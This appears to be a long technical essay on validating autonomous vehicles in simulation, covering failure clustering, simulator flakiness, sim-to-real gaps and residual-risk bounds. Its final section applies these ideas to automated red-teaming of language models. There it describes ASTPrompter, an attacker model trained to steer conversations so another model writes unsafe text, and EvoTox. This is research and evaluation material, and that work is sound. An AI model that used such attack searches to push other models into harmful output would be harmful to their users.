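Choosing the number of clusters is partly a matter of judgement. scenoRITA uses DBSCAN, which doesn't need this number in advance. It groups points in dense regions and leaves isolated ones ungrouped, but the user still has to choose how close two points must be to count as neighbours. A sensible check is to vary that distance, or the number of clusters in K-means, and to repeat the grouping on half of the failures. Groups that appear with only one setting are weak evidence of separate weaknesses.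 Isolated points are also worth examining, because a rare kind of failure may appear only once in the sample.

### From a cluster to a triggering condition

A cluster is more useful once engineers can state what its members have in common. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, generates such descriptions in signal temporal logic. In the braking example, a description might be

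G[0, 0.7 s] (obstacle missed)

meaning that the detector misses the obstacle throughout the first 0.7 seconds. Corso finds these formulas with genetic programming, a form of evolutionary search that changes and recombines formulas and favours those whose disturbances cause failures. One formula can replace hundreds of individual sequences, and an engineer can read it.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises this approach for concentrating on the most likely failures and generally missing the variety of possible failures. Engineers could partly avoid this by looking for a separate formula for each cluster of failures. The formula is also limited to quantities that the search varied, so a search that only edits the list of perceived objects can't produce a description of the weather.

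A description of a cluster also has to be checked against runs that passed. Rain in 90 percent of a cluster's failures is not evidence that rain caused them if it rained in 90 percent of all runs. Even a real difference may come from the search itself, which tends to keep whatever settings its first failure had.

It is therefore best to treat the description as a hypothesis and design tests that could refute it. An engineer might guess from Bernhard's cluster that the detector misses pedestrians when the sun is less than one degree above the horizon. New runs with the sun at that height, but with different pedestrians and streets, should then fail often. If the hypothesis implies that at least half of them fail, ten runs without a failure would have a probability of less than 0.1 percent, so the engineer could reject the hypothesis. Most of the original failures should also disappear when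 they are rerun with the sun at 10 degrees. If they don't, the low sun wasn't necessary for the failures that remain.

Either the low sun or the simulated lights, which hadn't yet come on, could explain the same cluster of failures. Switching the lights on without moving the sun would show which explanation is right. If the detector then finds the pedestrian, the triggering condition is an unlit pedestrian in poor light, and engineers should also look for it on unlit roads at night.

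## Is a failure found in simulation a real one?

Many of Bernhard's left-turn failures may exist only in the simulator. In 80 of the 91, the sun had almost set and the simulated street lamps hadn't yet come on. If real lamps come on earlier, cars won't meet those conditions on streets with lamps. Random testing found no failures in 1,000 runs of the left-turn scenario, whereas most of the failures that guided search found involved this possible quirk of the simulator.

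Any search can find crashes caused by simulator errors, because a run gets the same score whether the car's weakness or the simulator's error caused the crash. Rendering artefacts far from a recorded path can lead a search to false failures in the same way. A likelihood term doesn't prevent this, because p(x) measures how probable the disturbances are, not how accurately the simulator responds to them. If ordinary disturbances trigger a simulator bug, adaptive stress testing will rank the resulting crash above a genuine one that needs a rare series of missed detections.

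Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, found such a bug in CARLA. In one scenario the car drove through a street barrier in all ten repeats, and the simulator recorded between zero and five collisions. A search that rewards collisions could keep returning to that barrier, so engineers need to check each counterexample before they act on it.

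### Is the disturbance possible?

A disturbance sequence can be impossible even when every step is within its permitted range. Suppose a search places another car 2 metres too far left in one frame and 2 metres too far right in the next. At 20 frames per second, the car appears to move sideways at 80 m/s. A detector might produce this output by switching between two objects, but only if the scene contains a second object. Similarly, a patch of mud on a lidar sensor has to stay in the same place from one sweep to the next, although raindrops can change.

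A disturbance model can also assign almost no probability to realistic sequences of errors. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* treats its noise model as an upper limit on the errors of a truck's sensors, but the model limits only their size, not how long they last. Because it draws an independent error at every time step, the probability that 100 errors in a row are all at least one standard deviation to the left is about 10⁻⁸⁰. If a sensor instead has one constant error per drive, with the same standard deviation, this happens in 16 percent of drives.

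### Could the car have avoided the crash?

To avoid what Li and colleagues call false rejection, engineers can compare the deceleration needed to prevent the crash with what the vehicle can deliver. For a car closing in on a vehicle that keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

(difference in speed)² / (2 × available distance)

The car in the braking example travels at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and must stop 2 metres before an obstacle that appears 40 metres ahead. Stopping within those 38 metres takes a deceleration of 20²/(2 × 38) = 5.3 m/s², so the car can stop in time. If the obstacle appears 20 metres ahead, the car needs 11.1 m/s², and braking alone could not prevent the violation even with perfect perception.

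The result depends on when engineers calculate the required deceleration. After 14 missed frames, the car in the first case has 24 metres available and needs to brake at 8.3 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. An engineer who looked only at that moment would call the violation unavoidable, although the missed detections caused it. The required deceleration also rises without limit as the gap closes, so it is not very informative just before impact. It reached 43.6 m/s² in the truck study, which used this measure to count four collisions as unavoidable. A fairer test would start when a correct perception system could first have recognised the danger.

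Sometimes the calculation of whether a crash was avoidable has to start before the obstacle becomes visible. In fog that hides everything beyond 20 metres, a car travelling at 20 m/s can't stop in time for a stationary obstacle, but a competent driver would have slowed down. With a one-second reaction time and the same brakes and margin, the highest safe speed is about 11 m/s. The crash was therefore avoidable, and the mistake was driving too fast for the visibility.

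### Does the failure happen again?

Running the same test twice doesn't always give the same result. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports significant variation in CARLA between runs with identical starting conditions. Osikowicz and colleagues name several likely causes, including parallel tasks that finish in a different order, rounding errors and software that relies on the computer's clock instead of simulated time.

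When 128 CARLA scenarios were run ten times each with the same driving software, the number of violations varied between runs in 40 of them (31 percent). At one four-way junction, the car passed safely in some runs, but in others it got stuck, hit one vehicle or hit several. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, repeated runs gave identical results for each of the 200 scenarios tested, though that test used different driving software.

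Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, also repeated each test ten times, using five combinations of simulator and driving software. They counted how many tests passed in some runs and failed in others. For the requirement with the most such tests, their share ranged from 1 to 74 percent across the five combinations.

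Discarding all of these tests would be a mistake, because a small difference in timing can also decide a close encounter on a real road. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 unstable tests, and only one showed something physically impossible, with the streets disappearing from under the car. In 28, the runs differed in ordinary ways, such as the car hitting another vehicle in some runs but not in others.

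One passing rerun is weak evidence that a failure was not real. If a test fails in 10 percent of runs, ten reruns will all pass 35 percent of the time. But repeating tests is an inefficient way to find new failures. In 1,000 tests of the driving software Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 violations of the distance to other vehicles with one run per test, and 66 when they kept the worst of ten runs. At the single-run rate, using those 10,000 runs on different tests would have produced about 190.

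Unstable results also make probability estimates unreliable. The formulas for importance sampling assume that a disturbance sequence x fully determines whether the car fails. If the same x sometimes leads to a crash and sometimes doesn't, something outside the disturbance model is affecting the result, and p(x) doesn't account for it.

A failure can also repeat on every run and still be false, as the street barrier shows. Running the test in a second simulator may expose such a bug. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes combining simulators on the grounds that results they agree on should be more reliable. However, the second simulator must also run the real perception software. If it gives the car the true positions of objects, a failure caused by perception errors will disappear, and engineers may wrongly dismiss it.

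### Does it survive small changes?

Engineers can rerun a simulated crash with small changes, such as moving the other vehicle slightly, changing its colour or shifting the sun by a degree. If the crash disappears, it may have depended on an exact coincidence in the simulator. The truck study's regenerated error sequences passed a test of this kind, because they also caused collisions in scenarios similar to the original.

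Failures limited to a narrow range of conditions can still matter often in practice. The failures Bernhard found covered only about one degree of sun height, but near the horizon in Germany the sun takes roughly six minutes or more to move that far, and it does so every morning and evening. If the failures are real, many cars would be exposed to them every day.

Another useful change is to remove everything from the test that isn't needed to cause the failure. Delta debugging does this automatically by cutting out part of a test, rerunning it and keeping the shorter version if it still fails. It stops when it can't remove anything more. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) adapts the method to simulations whose results vary between runs by running each shortened test several times before judging it. The shortened tests often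 reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The experiments used a lift controller, a small wheeled robot and a robotic arm, so the benefit for road vehicles is still uncertain.

### From simulation to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated results with those of a real car. The car, a Lincoln running Apollo with lidar-based perception, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a digital copy of the test track and varied the pedestrian's start time, distance walked before hesitating and length of hesitation. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other.

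About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests and repeated them on the track, using a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track runs matched the simulated result 62.5 percent of the time for the unsafe tests and 93.3 percent for the safe ones. If the simulation had no predictive value, this much agreement would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time, treating the runs as independent. But the figure for the unsafe tests is based on only eight runs, five of them unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25 to 90 percent. The researchers also left out one group of simulated failures because the track equipment couldn't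 easily reproduce them.

The agreement is weaker evidence about perception. Fremont and colleagues attribute four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, one to prediction and only one to perception. In that last run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second and the car hit it. Another run of the same test was unsafe because the planner alternated between yielding and overtaking. A simulated failure and a track failure can therefore look alike but have different causes.

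Some of the disagreement came from the track equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown. To reduce this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timing from the track. The simulated paths still differed much more from the real ones than from each other. The researchers conclude that their simulator wasn't accurate enough to support safety guarantees for the real car.

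More recent evidence suggests that simulated sensor data accounts for much of the difference between simulated and real tests. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares matching tests in a simulator, on a small real car with a camera and lidar, on the real car with fully simulated sensor data, and on the real car with virtual objects added to real sensor data. Differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved, and adding virtual objects to real data reproduced real failures best. The car drove on indoor tracks a few metres across, so the results may not apply to full-size vehicles.

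Tian and colleagues had more encouraging results on a full-size vehicle, where they reproduced 60 to 92 percent of sampled violations, depending on the sensor fault. The truck study didn't examine whether its collisions would occur outside the simulator.

Even a test with real sensors isn't enough if its software differs from the version in the car. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of companies that test automated driving, reports one participant's observation that a neural network may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for a vehicle's computer. A final check should therefore use the converted network on the vehicle's own hardware.

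### The case for imperfect simulators

Some researchers argue that a simulator doesn't need to be realistic in every respect, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time but doesn't put an unsafe car on the road. Sorokin and colleagues likewise consider false alarms less serious than missed failures, because false alarms only waste search effort.

This argument holds if checking a failure takes little time. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. Depending on the driving system, only 6.5 or 9.3 percent of the failures in the simple simulator also occurred in the detailed one. At those rates, engineers need 11 to 15 detailed runs to confirm one failure, which a computer can do overnight. On a test track, by contrast, Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up one scenario, and another half day for around 25 runs.

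The argument also holds only if false alarms don't displace real failures. A search can run only so many simulations, and each one that goes to a simulator bug leaves fewer for finding the car's own weaknesses. For example, Sorokin and colleagues' cut-in searches in the simple simulator produced no confirmed failures.

Innes and Ramamoorthy argue instead that photorealistic images may be unnecessary. If a perception error model makes the same mistakes as the real detector in the same situations, the planner receives the same information, whatever the simulated road looks like. This holds only if the model includes every kind of error and everything that affects those errors. Their own model has two omissions, both of which cause a search to miss real failures rather than report false ones. It never produces false detections, so the search can't find cases where the car brakes for an obstacle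 that isn't there. It also leaves out conditions such as low sun that can cause long runs of missed detections.

Missed failures are harder to deal with because a passed test gives engineers no reason to investigate. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, call the result "false confidence". To measure the problem, Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of tests that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian scenario 20 percent failed, and in the lane-change scenario 16 percent did. (They write that the simple simulators missed failures more often than they raised false alarms, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite.) The reruns can't reveal failures that the detailed simulator also misses.

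Engineers can look for failures that simulation missed by repeating some of the passed tests under more realistic conditions, but the simulated safety margin is an unreliable guide to which tests to repeat. In one of Fremont and colleagues' tests, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two clearly safe tests. On the track, the distance was 6.36 metres in one run, 5.73 in another and 1.94 in a third, which was nearly a collision. The researchers had included this test because its settings were close to those of simulated failures. If they had chosen only the passed tests with the smallest simulated margins, they could have missed it.

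## What does a search show about the risk that remains?

Engineers who search hard for failures and find none may conclude that the residual risk, meaning the risk of harm that remains in operation, is low. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The search space contains the dangerous conditions.
2. The search would have found a failure there if one existed.
3. The disturbance model gives each condition the probability it has on the road.
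4. The simulator responds as the real car and its surroundings would.
5. The safety requirement counts every harmful outcome as a failure.

If engineers are 90 percent sure of each premise, and the premises are independent, they can be only 59 percent sure of all five.

Search spaces always leave something out. For example, Dreossi and colleagues described each road picture with three numbers, which couldn't represent a dirty lens. Disturbance models are hardest to check for rare conditions, because there is the least data on them. Sorokin and colleagues' reruns showed that a simple simulator can miss many failures.

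Requirements can be too lenient. Li and colleagues call the result "false acceptance" and give the example of a car that drives through a green light without having to change its speed. A car that ignores traffic lights would have done the same, so the tester can't tell whether the car drove well or recklessly. If a requirement covers only the test vehicle's own collisions, the vehicle can also meet it despite a needless hard stop that makes a following driver swerve into a barrier.

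### No failures in 2,000 runs

Whether the search would have found a failure depends on how it chose its tests. If a tester draws N runs independently from the disturbance model, and each fails with probability μ, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − μ)ᴺ. Setting this to 5 percent gives an upper bound on μ:

μ ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

For the 2,000 random runs in the Torc truck study, the bound is about 0.15 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that 95 percent confidence means that, if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. The probability that the bound is correct also depends on what the engineers believed beforehand, so it need not be 95 percent.

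The bound applies only to that cut-in scenario and noise model, and it is weak. A truck that met ten such cut-ins a day and failed in 0.15 percent of them would crash about every 67 days. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure.

Finding no failure in 2,000 adaptively chosen runs does not by itself give such a bound. Suppose spray from trucks causes a crash in 1 percent of runs drawn from the disturbance model. The chance that 2,000 random runs all miss it is about 2 in a billion. An adaptive search might draw 100 random runs, find that fog reduces the margin most, and use the other 1,900 to test fog. Only the first 100 runs then support a bound, of about 3 percent, and the chance that they all miss the spray crash is 37 percent.

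An adaptive search that finds no failures is still evidence if engineers know how reliably it finds weaknesses. They could measure this by planting weaknesses, such as making the detector ignore grey vans, and counting how many the search finds. Suppose it finds 90 percent of them, and the engineers had put the chance of a real weakness of this kind at 50 percent. If the search then finds nothing in the unmodified system, that chance falls to about 9 percent. This figure doesn't measure how often a weakness would cause a crash, and it applies only to weaknesses that resemble the planted ones.

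### Driving outside the simulated conditions

Suppose the simulation covers 99.9 percent of the situations a car will meet, and nobody knows anything about the rest. The overall failure probability is

P(fail) = 0.999 × P(fail inside) + 0.001 × P(fail outside)

Since P(fail outside) could be as high as 1, the bound on P(fail) can't go below 0.1 percent. Adding the bound from 2,000 random runs brings the total to about 0.25 percent. A billion runs without a failure would reduce it only to about 0.1 percent.

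To lower this floor, engineers need to learn something about the other situations or keep the car out of them. For example, if they could show that the car recognises unfamiliar conditions and stops safely in 99 percent of cases, the floor would fall to 0.001 percent. They also need evidence for the 0.1 percent figure. If about 3,000 situations chosen at random from real driving all fell within the simulated conditions, that would support the figure with 95 percent confidence. But someone has to judge whether each situation fell within those conditions, which is difficult if nobody thought to list the feature that matters.

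### Measuring coverage

One response is to measure how much of the search space the tests have covered. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, ask what engineers can conclude when a search finds no failures. Their method divides the search space into boxes and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values in each. It classifies a box as passing if the predictions are clearly above zero and failing if they are clearly below, and splits the undecided boxes for further testing. It then estimates the share of the search space that fails.

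On a mathematical test function with several separate failing regions, random sampling gave an estimate that 17.0 percent of the input space fails. Part-X's statistical models gave 17.7 percent, while counting every undecided box as failing gave 32 percent. Regions of that size are far easier to find than the rare failures of a mature driving system.

As with Bernhard's sun heights, this share depends on the chosen ranges and isn't a probability for real driving. Engineers could weight each box by its probability under the disturbance model, but the result would be only as accurate as that model.

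Any coverage measure depends on test results also applying to similar, untested cases. Li and colleagues undermine this assumption by finding that most of the eight autopilots can pass a harder test and still fail an easier one. Coverage measures also depend on "determinacy", which means that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one state would also complete it from every state along the way. Most of the autopilots lacked this property too. The researchers conclude that strong enough guarantees are currently impossible, and recommend designing autopilots to avoid both problems.

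### Estimating undiscovered failures

Software testers face the same problem in fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats fuzzing like an ecologist's survey of species. If many species in a sample appear only once, the survey probably missed many more.

In this field, "residual risk" means the probability that the next test input triggers an undiscovered bug, not the risk of harm in operation. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out how to bound it:

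P(new bug) ≤ P(new code) ≤ expected number of new code elements

"New code" means parts of the program that no earlier test has executed. The Good-Turing estimator approximates the probability that the next test will execute new code by dividing the number of parts that exactly one test has executed by the number of tests.

The same idea can help with driving failures. Suppose 2,000 random runs contain 40 failures: 25 caused by low sun, 12 by spray, and three by other causes that each occurred once. Because three causes occurred only once, the probability that the next random run fails from a new cause is roughly 3/2,000, or 0.15 percent. About that much risk may remain even if engineers fix every problem they found.

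The estimator can be badly wrong when one test reveals many new code elements at once. In an example by Lee and Böhme, four elements have been seen only once after 99 tests, which gives an estimate of 0.04. The next test enters an unexplored part of the program and raises the number of elements seen only once to 1,021. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is useless as a bound on a probability because a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one element seen only once, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. On eight real programs, this reduced the typical error to a fifth of the original estimator's.

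These estimates assume that every test comes from the same distribution. Many fuzzers instead keep the inputs that reach new code and modify them further, so the chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this "adaptive bias". They found that estimators made for random testing substantially underestimate the risk, and that an engineer who relies on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early.

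Corrections for adaptive bias are still imprecise. When Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on adaptive fuzzing, one gave estimates at least 100 times too low for every program. The other two gave estimates that were on average about 70 and 33 times too high, which wastes testing time but is safer than underestimating.

Applying the method to driving searches raises two further problems. First, a neural network typically runs the same code for every image, so code coverage reveals almost nothing about a detector. Testers would have to count something else, such as kinds of behaviour, and the bound would hold only if every new failure also showed up as a new kind of behaviour. Second, the estimate describes the testing process. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes it as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester finds something the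 tester missed. For an adaptive driving search, even a perfect estimate would apply only to the search's next test, so it would not measure the car's risk over its next mile.

### Guarantees from a fresh sample

Engineers can combine a search with a guarantee if they keep the two steps separate. Dietrich and colleagues first search adaptively to find where failures occur. They then fix the proposal distribution, draw new independent runs from it and calculate an upper bound on the risk from those runs alone. In their quadrotor test, the learned region missed some failures, but the bound remained valid because 85 percent of the new runs came from the original distribution.

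In a second test, on a car with adaptive cruise control, the true failure probability was about 0.00845. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the paper's bound and this value shrank almost tenfold, compared with about threefold for the usual method of counting failures in random runs. The 0.00845 is not a crash rate on real roads, because the starting conditions were drawn from a uniform distribution.

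*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) presents an earlier version of the bounds that Arief and colleagues calculate by enclosing all failures in a learned region. The method can start from the runs of any black-box search. In a later talk, *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* (2025), Arief acknowledges that the bound becomes loose when there are many disturbances, and that it may be hard to guarantee that the region contains every failure.

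These methods address only whether the tests would have revealed the failures. They still assume that the disturbance model and the simulator are correct.

### Can a noise model cover every sensor?

If the truck study's noise model is an upper limit on sensor errors, a planner that is safe under it should also be safe with any sensor that meets the specification. But the model doesn't limit how long errors last, so the planner could still be unsafe with a sensor whose errors are smaller but last longer.

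Suppose a planner fails if another vehicle's perceived position is, on average, more than 1 metre too far left over ten frames. The noise model draws an independent error in each frame, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. These errors largely cancel out, so the average has a standard deviation of only 0.32 metres, and the planner fails in about 0.08 percent of cases. Now suppose the real sensor has a smaller standard deviation in each frame, 0.6 metres, but its error stays the same for the whole drive. The error then doesn't cancel out, and the planner fails in 4.8 percent of cases, about 60 times as often.

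Smaller errors can also be more harmful than larger ones. Software might reject a position that jumps by 5 metres as implausible but act on one that shifts by 1 metre. A noise model can therefore serve as an upper bound only if engineers check that smaller errors are safer for the planner they are testing. The model must also limit how long errors last and how they occur together.

### What a repair does to the evidence

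In the example with six disturbance sequences, fixing the low-sun failure lowered the failure probability from 2 to 1.2 percent. That calculation assumed the repair changed nothing else. If engineers retrain the detector and it starts missing vehicles with unusual loads, causing a crash in 0.5 percent of approaches, the failure probability is 1.7 percent. Rerunning the low-sun failure wouldn't reveal the new one.

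When the software changes, the old estimate of the failure probability no longer applies, and neither does any bound calculated from runs without a failure. Engineers need a new random sample for the new version, and preferably a new search, because they may have tuned the repair to the failures that the old search found.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A version that fails in 0.15 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of passing 2,000 random runs. If engineers test 20 versions that are all equally bad, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reporting only the version that passed would be misleading, so engineers should either limit the number of attempts in advance or require more runs after each failed attempt.

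Earlier evidence still has some value, however. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much of it counts when the same car moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, if engineers are 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes to future work.

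*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes another option, which is to predict a new version's reliability from the trend in earlier failures, such as how often the automation had to disengage. This works only if the trend continues, which a single bad update can prevent.

### Kodiak's risk assessment

Kodiak, which develops autonomous trucks, uses a search for failures as an input to its risk estimates. Smith describes the process in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*, a company article that Robotics & Automation News (2026) reprinted in June. The company's probabilistic risk assessment divides driving into scenarios and estimates how often the truck meets each one, how likely a collision then is, and how severe the collision would be. Kodiak compares the resulting collision rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions.

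The search tool, BreakPoint, adds realistic errors that vary over time to the signals inside the driving software and steers them towards a simulated collision. Kodiak then estimates the risk from each failure found and enters it into the assessment. The assessment in turn shows where evidence is limited. The cycle repeats after each repair.

In an example from Smith, BreakPoint took minutes to find an unlikely failure in which perception could misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles on the industrial roads where Kodiak's trucks operate. The company estimates that the situation would occur about once in tens of thousands of miles of real driving. The discovery is useful, but such a failure isn't especially rare. If it occurred once in 50,000 miles, a fleet would encounter it about 20 times in a million miles.

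An invented calculation shows what the search contributes to such an estimate. Suppose a truck meets a stalled vehicle every 5,000 miles, misjudges its speed one time in 1,000, and then crashes half of the time:

1/5,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = 1 collision per 10 million miles

A search can show that a perception error leads to a crash, but estimating the risk also requires knowing how often that error occurs. This frequency has to come from a disturbance model or sensor data, and if it is off by a factor of ten, the estimated collision rate will be too.

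According to Smith, a lack of evidence counts against the truck in the assessment, which is better than treating untested scenarios as safe. But a scenario that nobody has listed has no estimate unless engineers add an allowance for the unknown. Smith describes the two tools as an engine for "collapsing the unknown hazardous quadrant" of ISO 21448, but finding some unknown hazardous scenarios doesn't show how many are left. The article includes no collision rates or uncertainty ranges, so outsiders can't judge how well the process works.

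### ISO 21448 and road data

Under ISO 21448, developers set acceptance criteria for the residual risk. A criterion can be qualitative, or it can be a number derived from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a certain distance. Developers evaluate known and unknown scenarios under separate clauses, and both clauses include an evaluation of residual risk. A recommendation on release follows, and the 2022 edition adds a clause on monitoring the vehicle in operation.

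If a search finds a failure and the repaired system passes when the test is rerun, developers have good evidence about that scenario. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence about unknown scenarios, so it needs support from random samples and road tests. Developers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. They should include the conditions the search covered, how it chose its tests, and the software version it examined.

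Road tests avoid the simulator's errors but take a very long time. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres takes about 300 million kilometres of driving without an accident. Engineers can reduce this distance by combining road data with evidence they already have, for example from simulation.

Conservative Bayesian inference does this without requiring a complete prior distribution, which would state how probable every possible failure rate is. Suppose engineers are 80 percent confident that the failure probability per scenario is at most 10⁻⁴, and want to show that it is below 10⁻³. The method assumes the worst distribution consistent with that belief, which here places the other 20 percent just above 10⁻³. After n road scenarios without a failure, their confidence is

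0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.8 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ]

This reaches 95 percent after about 1,730 scenarios, compared with about 3,000 for the simple bound. The reduction comes entirely from the initial 80 percent. If engineers based that figure on an adaptive search that found no failures, they would need to justify it as carefully as the road data.

The formula also assumes that the scenarios are independent, but consecutive miles share the same weather and roads. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if there is even a small doubt about independence, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence. This is because a long run of successes could mean either that the car is reliable or that one success makes the next more likely, whatever the car's reliability.

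The records also have to be detailed enough to distinguish between kinds of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous movement. They find that records which don't distinguish these two failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers try to interpret the records cautiously.

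Road data doesn't remove the need for simulation either. If the monitor brakes and no collision follows, the recording alone may not show whether braking was necessary. Engineers have to work out what would have happened without braking, often in simulation, so an inaccurate simulator can also affect the road evidence.

Salako and Muhammad also describe an approach by Bishop and colleagues in which a company starts with a limited deployment, uses its failure-free record to calculate a cautious prediction for the next period, and expands only as far as that prediction supports.

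## What carries over to automated red-teaming of language models?

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave before its users do, for example by getting it to write abuse. In automated red-teaming, a program searches for prompts or whole conversations that have this effect. It sends a prompt, scores the reply and uses the score to choose the next prompt, much as a search for driving failures chooses its next simulation. Most of the parts have a counterpart:

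| Driving | Language model |
|---|---|
| Disturbance, such as an error in a perceived position | Prompt, or one of the user's messages in a conversation |
| Disturbance model p(x) | Distribution of the inputs that users send |
| Robustness | Score from a judge, usually another model that rates how harmful a reply is |
| Safety requirement | Rules about what the model must not write or do |
| Counterexample | Transcript in which the model breaks those rules |

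Testers of a chatbot don't need a simulator, because they can send prompts to the same model that users will talk to. (An agent that edits files or spends money is different, since testers usually have to imitate the files and the shops.)

But a language model normally picks each token, meaning a word or part of a word, at random from a distribution. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal once and a harmful reply the next time. The failure probability combines both sources of chance:

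P(fail) = Σ p(prompt) × P(harmful reply | prompt)

where the sum runs over all prompts. A model can fail because of an unusual prompt that nearly always works, or because of a common prompt that works once in a million tries.

### Searching for likely prompts

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, applied adaptive stress testing (AST) to language models. They trained one model, the attacker, to continue a conversation in a way that makes another model, the defender, write something unsafe. Their version of the AST reward is

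reward = α × harm(reply) + ζ × harm(prompt and reply together) + γ × log p(prompt) / length

Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe text, supplies the harm scores. The likelihood p(prompt) is the probability that the defender would have written the attacker's text, the length is in tokens, and α, ζ and γ are weights. Each training round starts from a harmless Reddit conversation. The attacker writes two continuations, the defender replies to both, and the reward determines which continuation was better. This process repeats on both branches for further turns, and the attacker learns to prefer the better continuations.

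When ASTPrompter attacked Llama 3.1 8B, 39.0 percent of the model's replies were unsafe. The best of the other methods, an attacker fine-tuned on prompts known to provoke toxic text, reached 7.4 percent, and an untrained attacker reached 2.6 percent. ASTPrompter's prompts were about as likely as the fine-tuned attacker's, with an average log-probability per token of −3.7 compared with −3.5, so its higher success rate didn't come from much stranger text.

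Hardy and colleagues' attack lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.6 per token, compared with −3.1 for untrained text. They write that this is barely a change, but over a 20-token prompt it adds up to 12, which makes the prompt about 160,000 times less likely. The reward doesn't reflect this total because it divides by length. In the original AST, every further unlikely disturbance lowers the score, whereas this attacker can write a longer prompt without an added penalty.

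The likelihood also measures how likely the defender is to generate a prompt, not how likely people are to type it. The density of an image generator's latent codes has the same weakness. A company that runs a chatbot could do better by fitting p(prompt) to its users' conversations.

Another problem is that the attacker can raise the harm term for the prompt and reply together by writing an unsafe prompt. By that measure, 57.1 percent of exchanges were unsafe, while 39.0 percent of replies were unsafe on their own. This resembles the early AST driving tests in which the pedestrian was to blame for the crash. The experiment also used base models, which haven't been trained to refuse requests, so the success rates are weak evidence of how a finished chatbot would do.

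Other searches aim for natural prompts without estimating how common they are. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, an evolutionary search that uses a language model to rephrase a starting prompt and keeps the rephrasings that lead to more toxic replies. It worked on five models with between 7 and 671 billion parameters, and human raters found the prompts natural. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) aims for natural prompts because simple filters can block unnatural ones, though a prompt that passes such a filter may still be one that no user would send.

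### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a small model outputs one particular token on random inputs. They drew the inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and always took the model's most probable next token, so only the input was random. The true probabilities, which they measured with 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion), lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ model calls (65,536).

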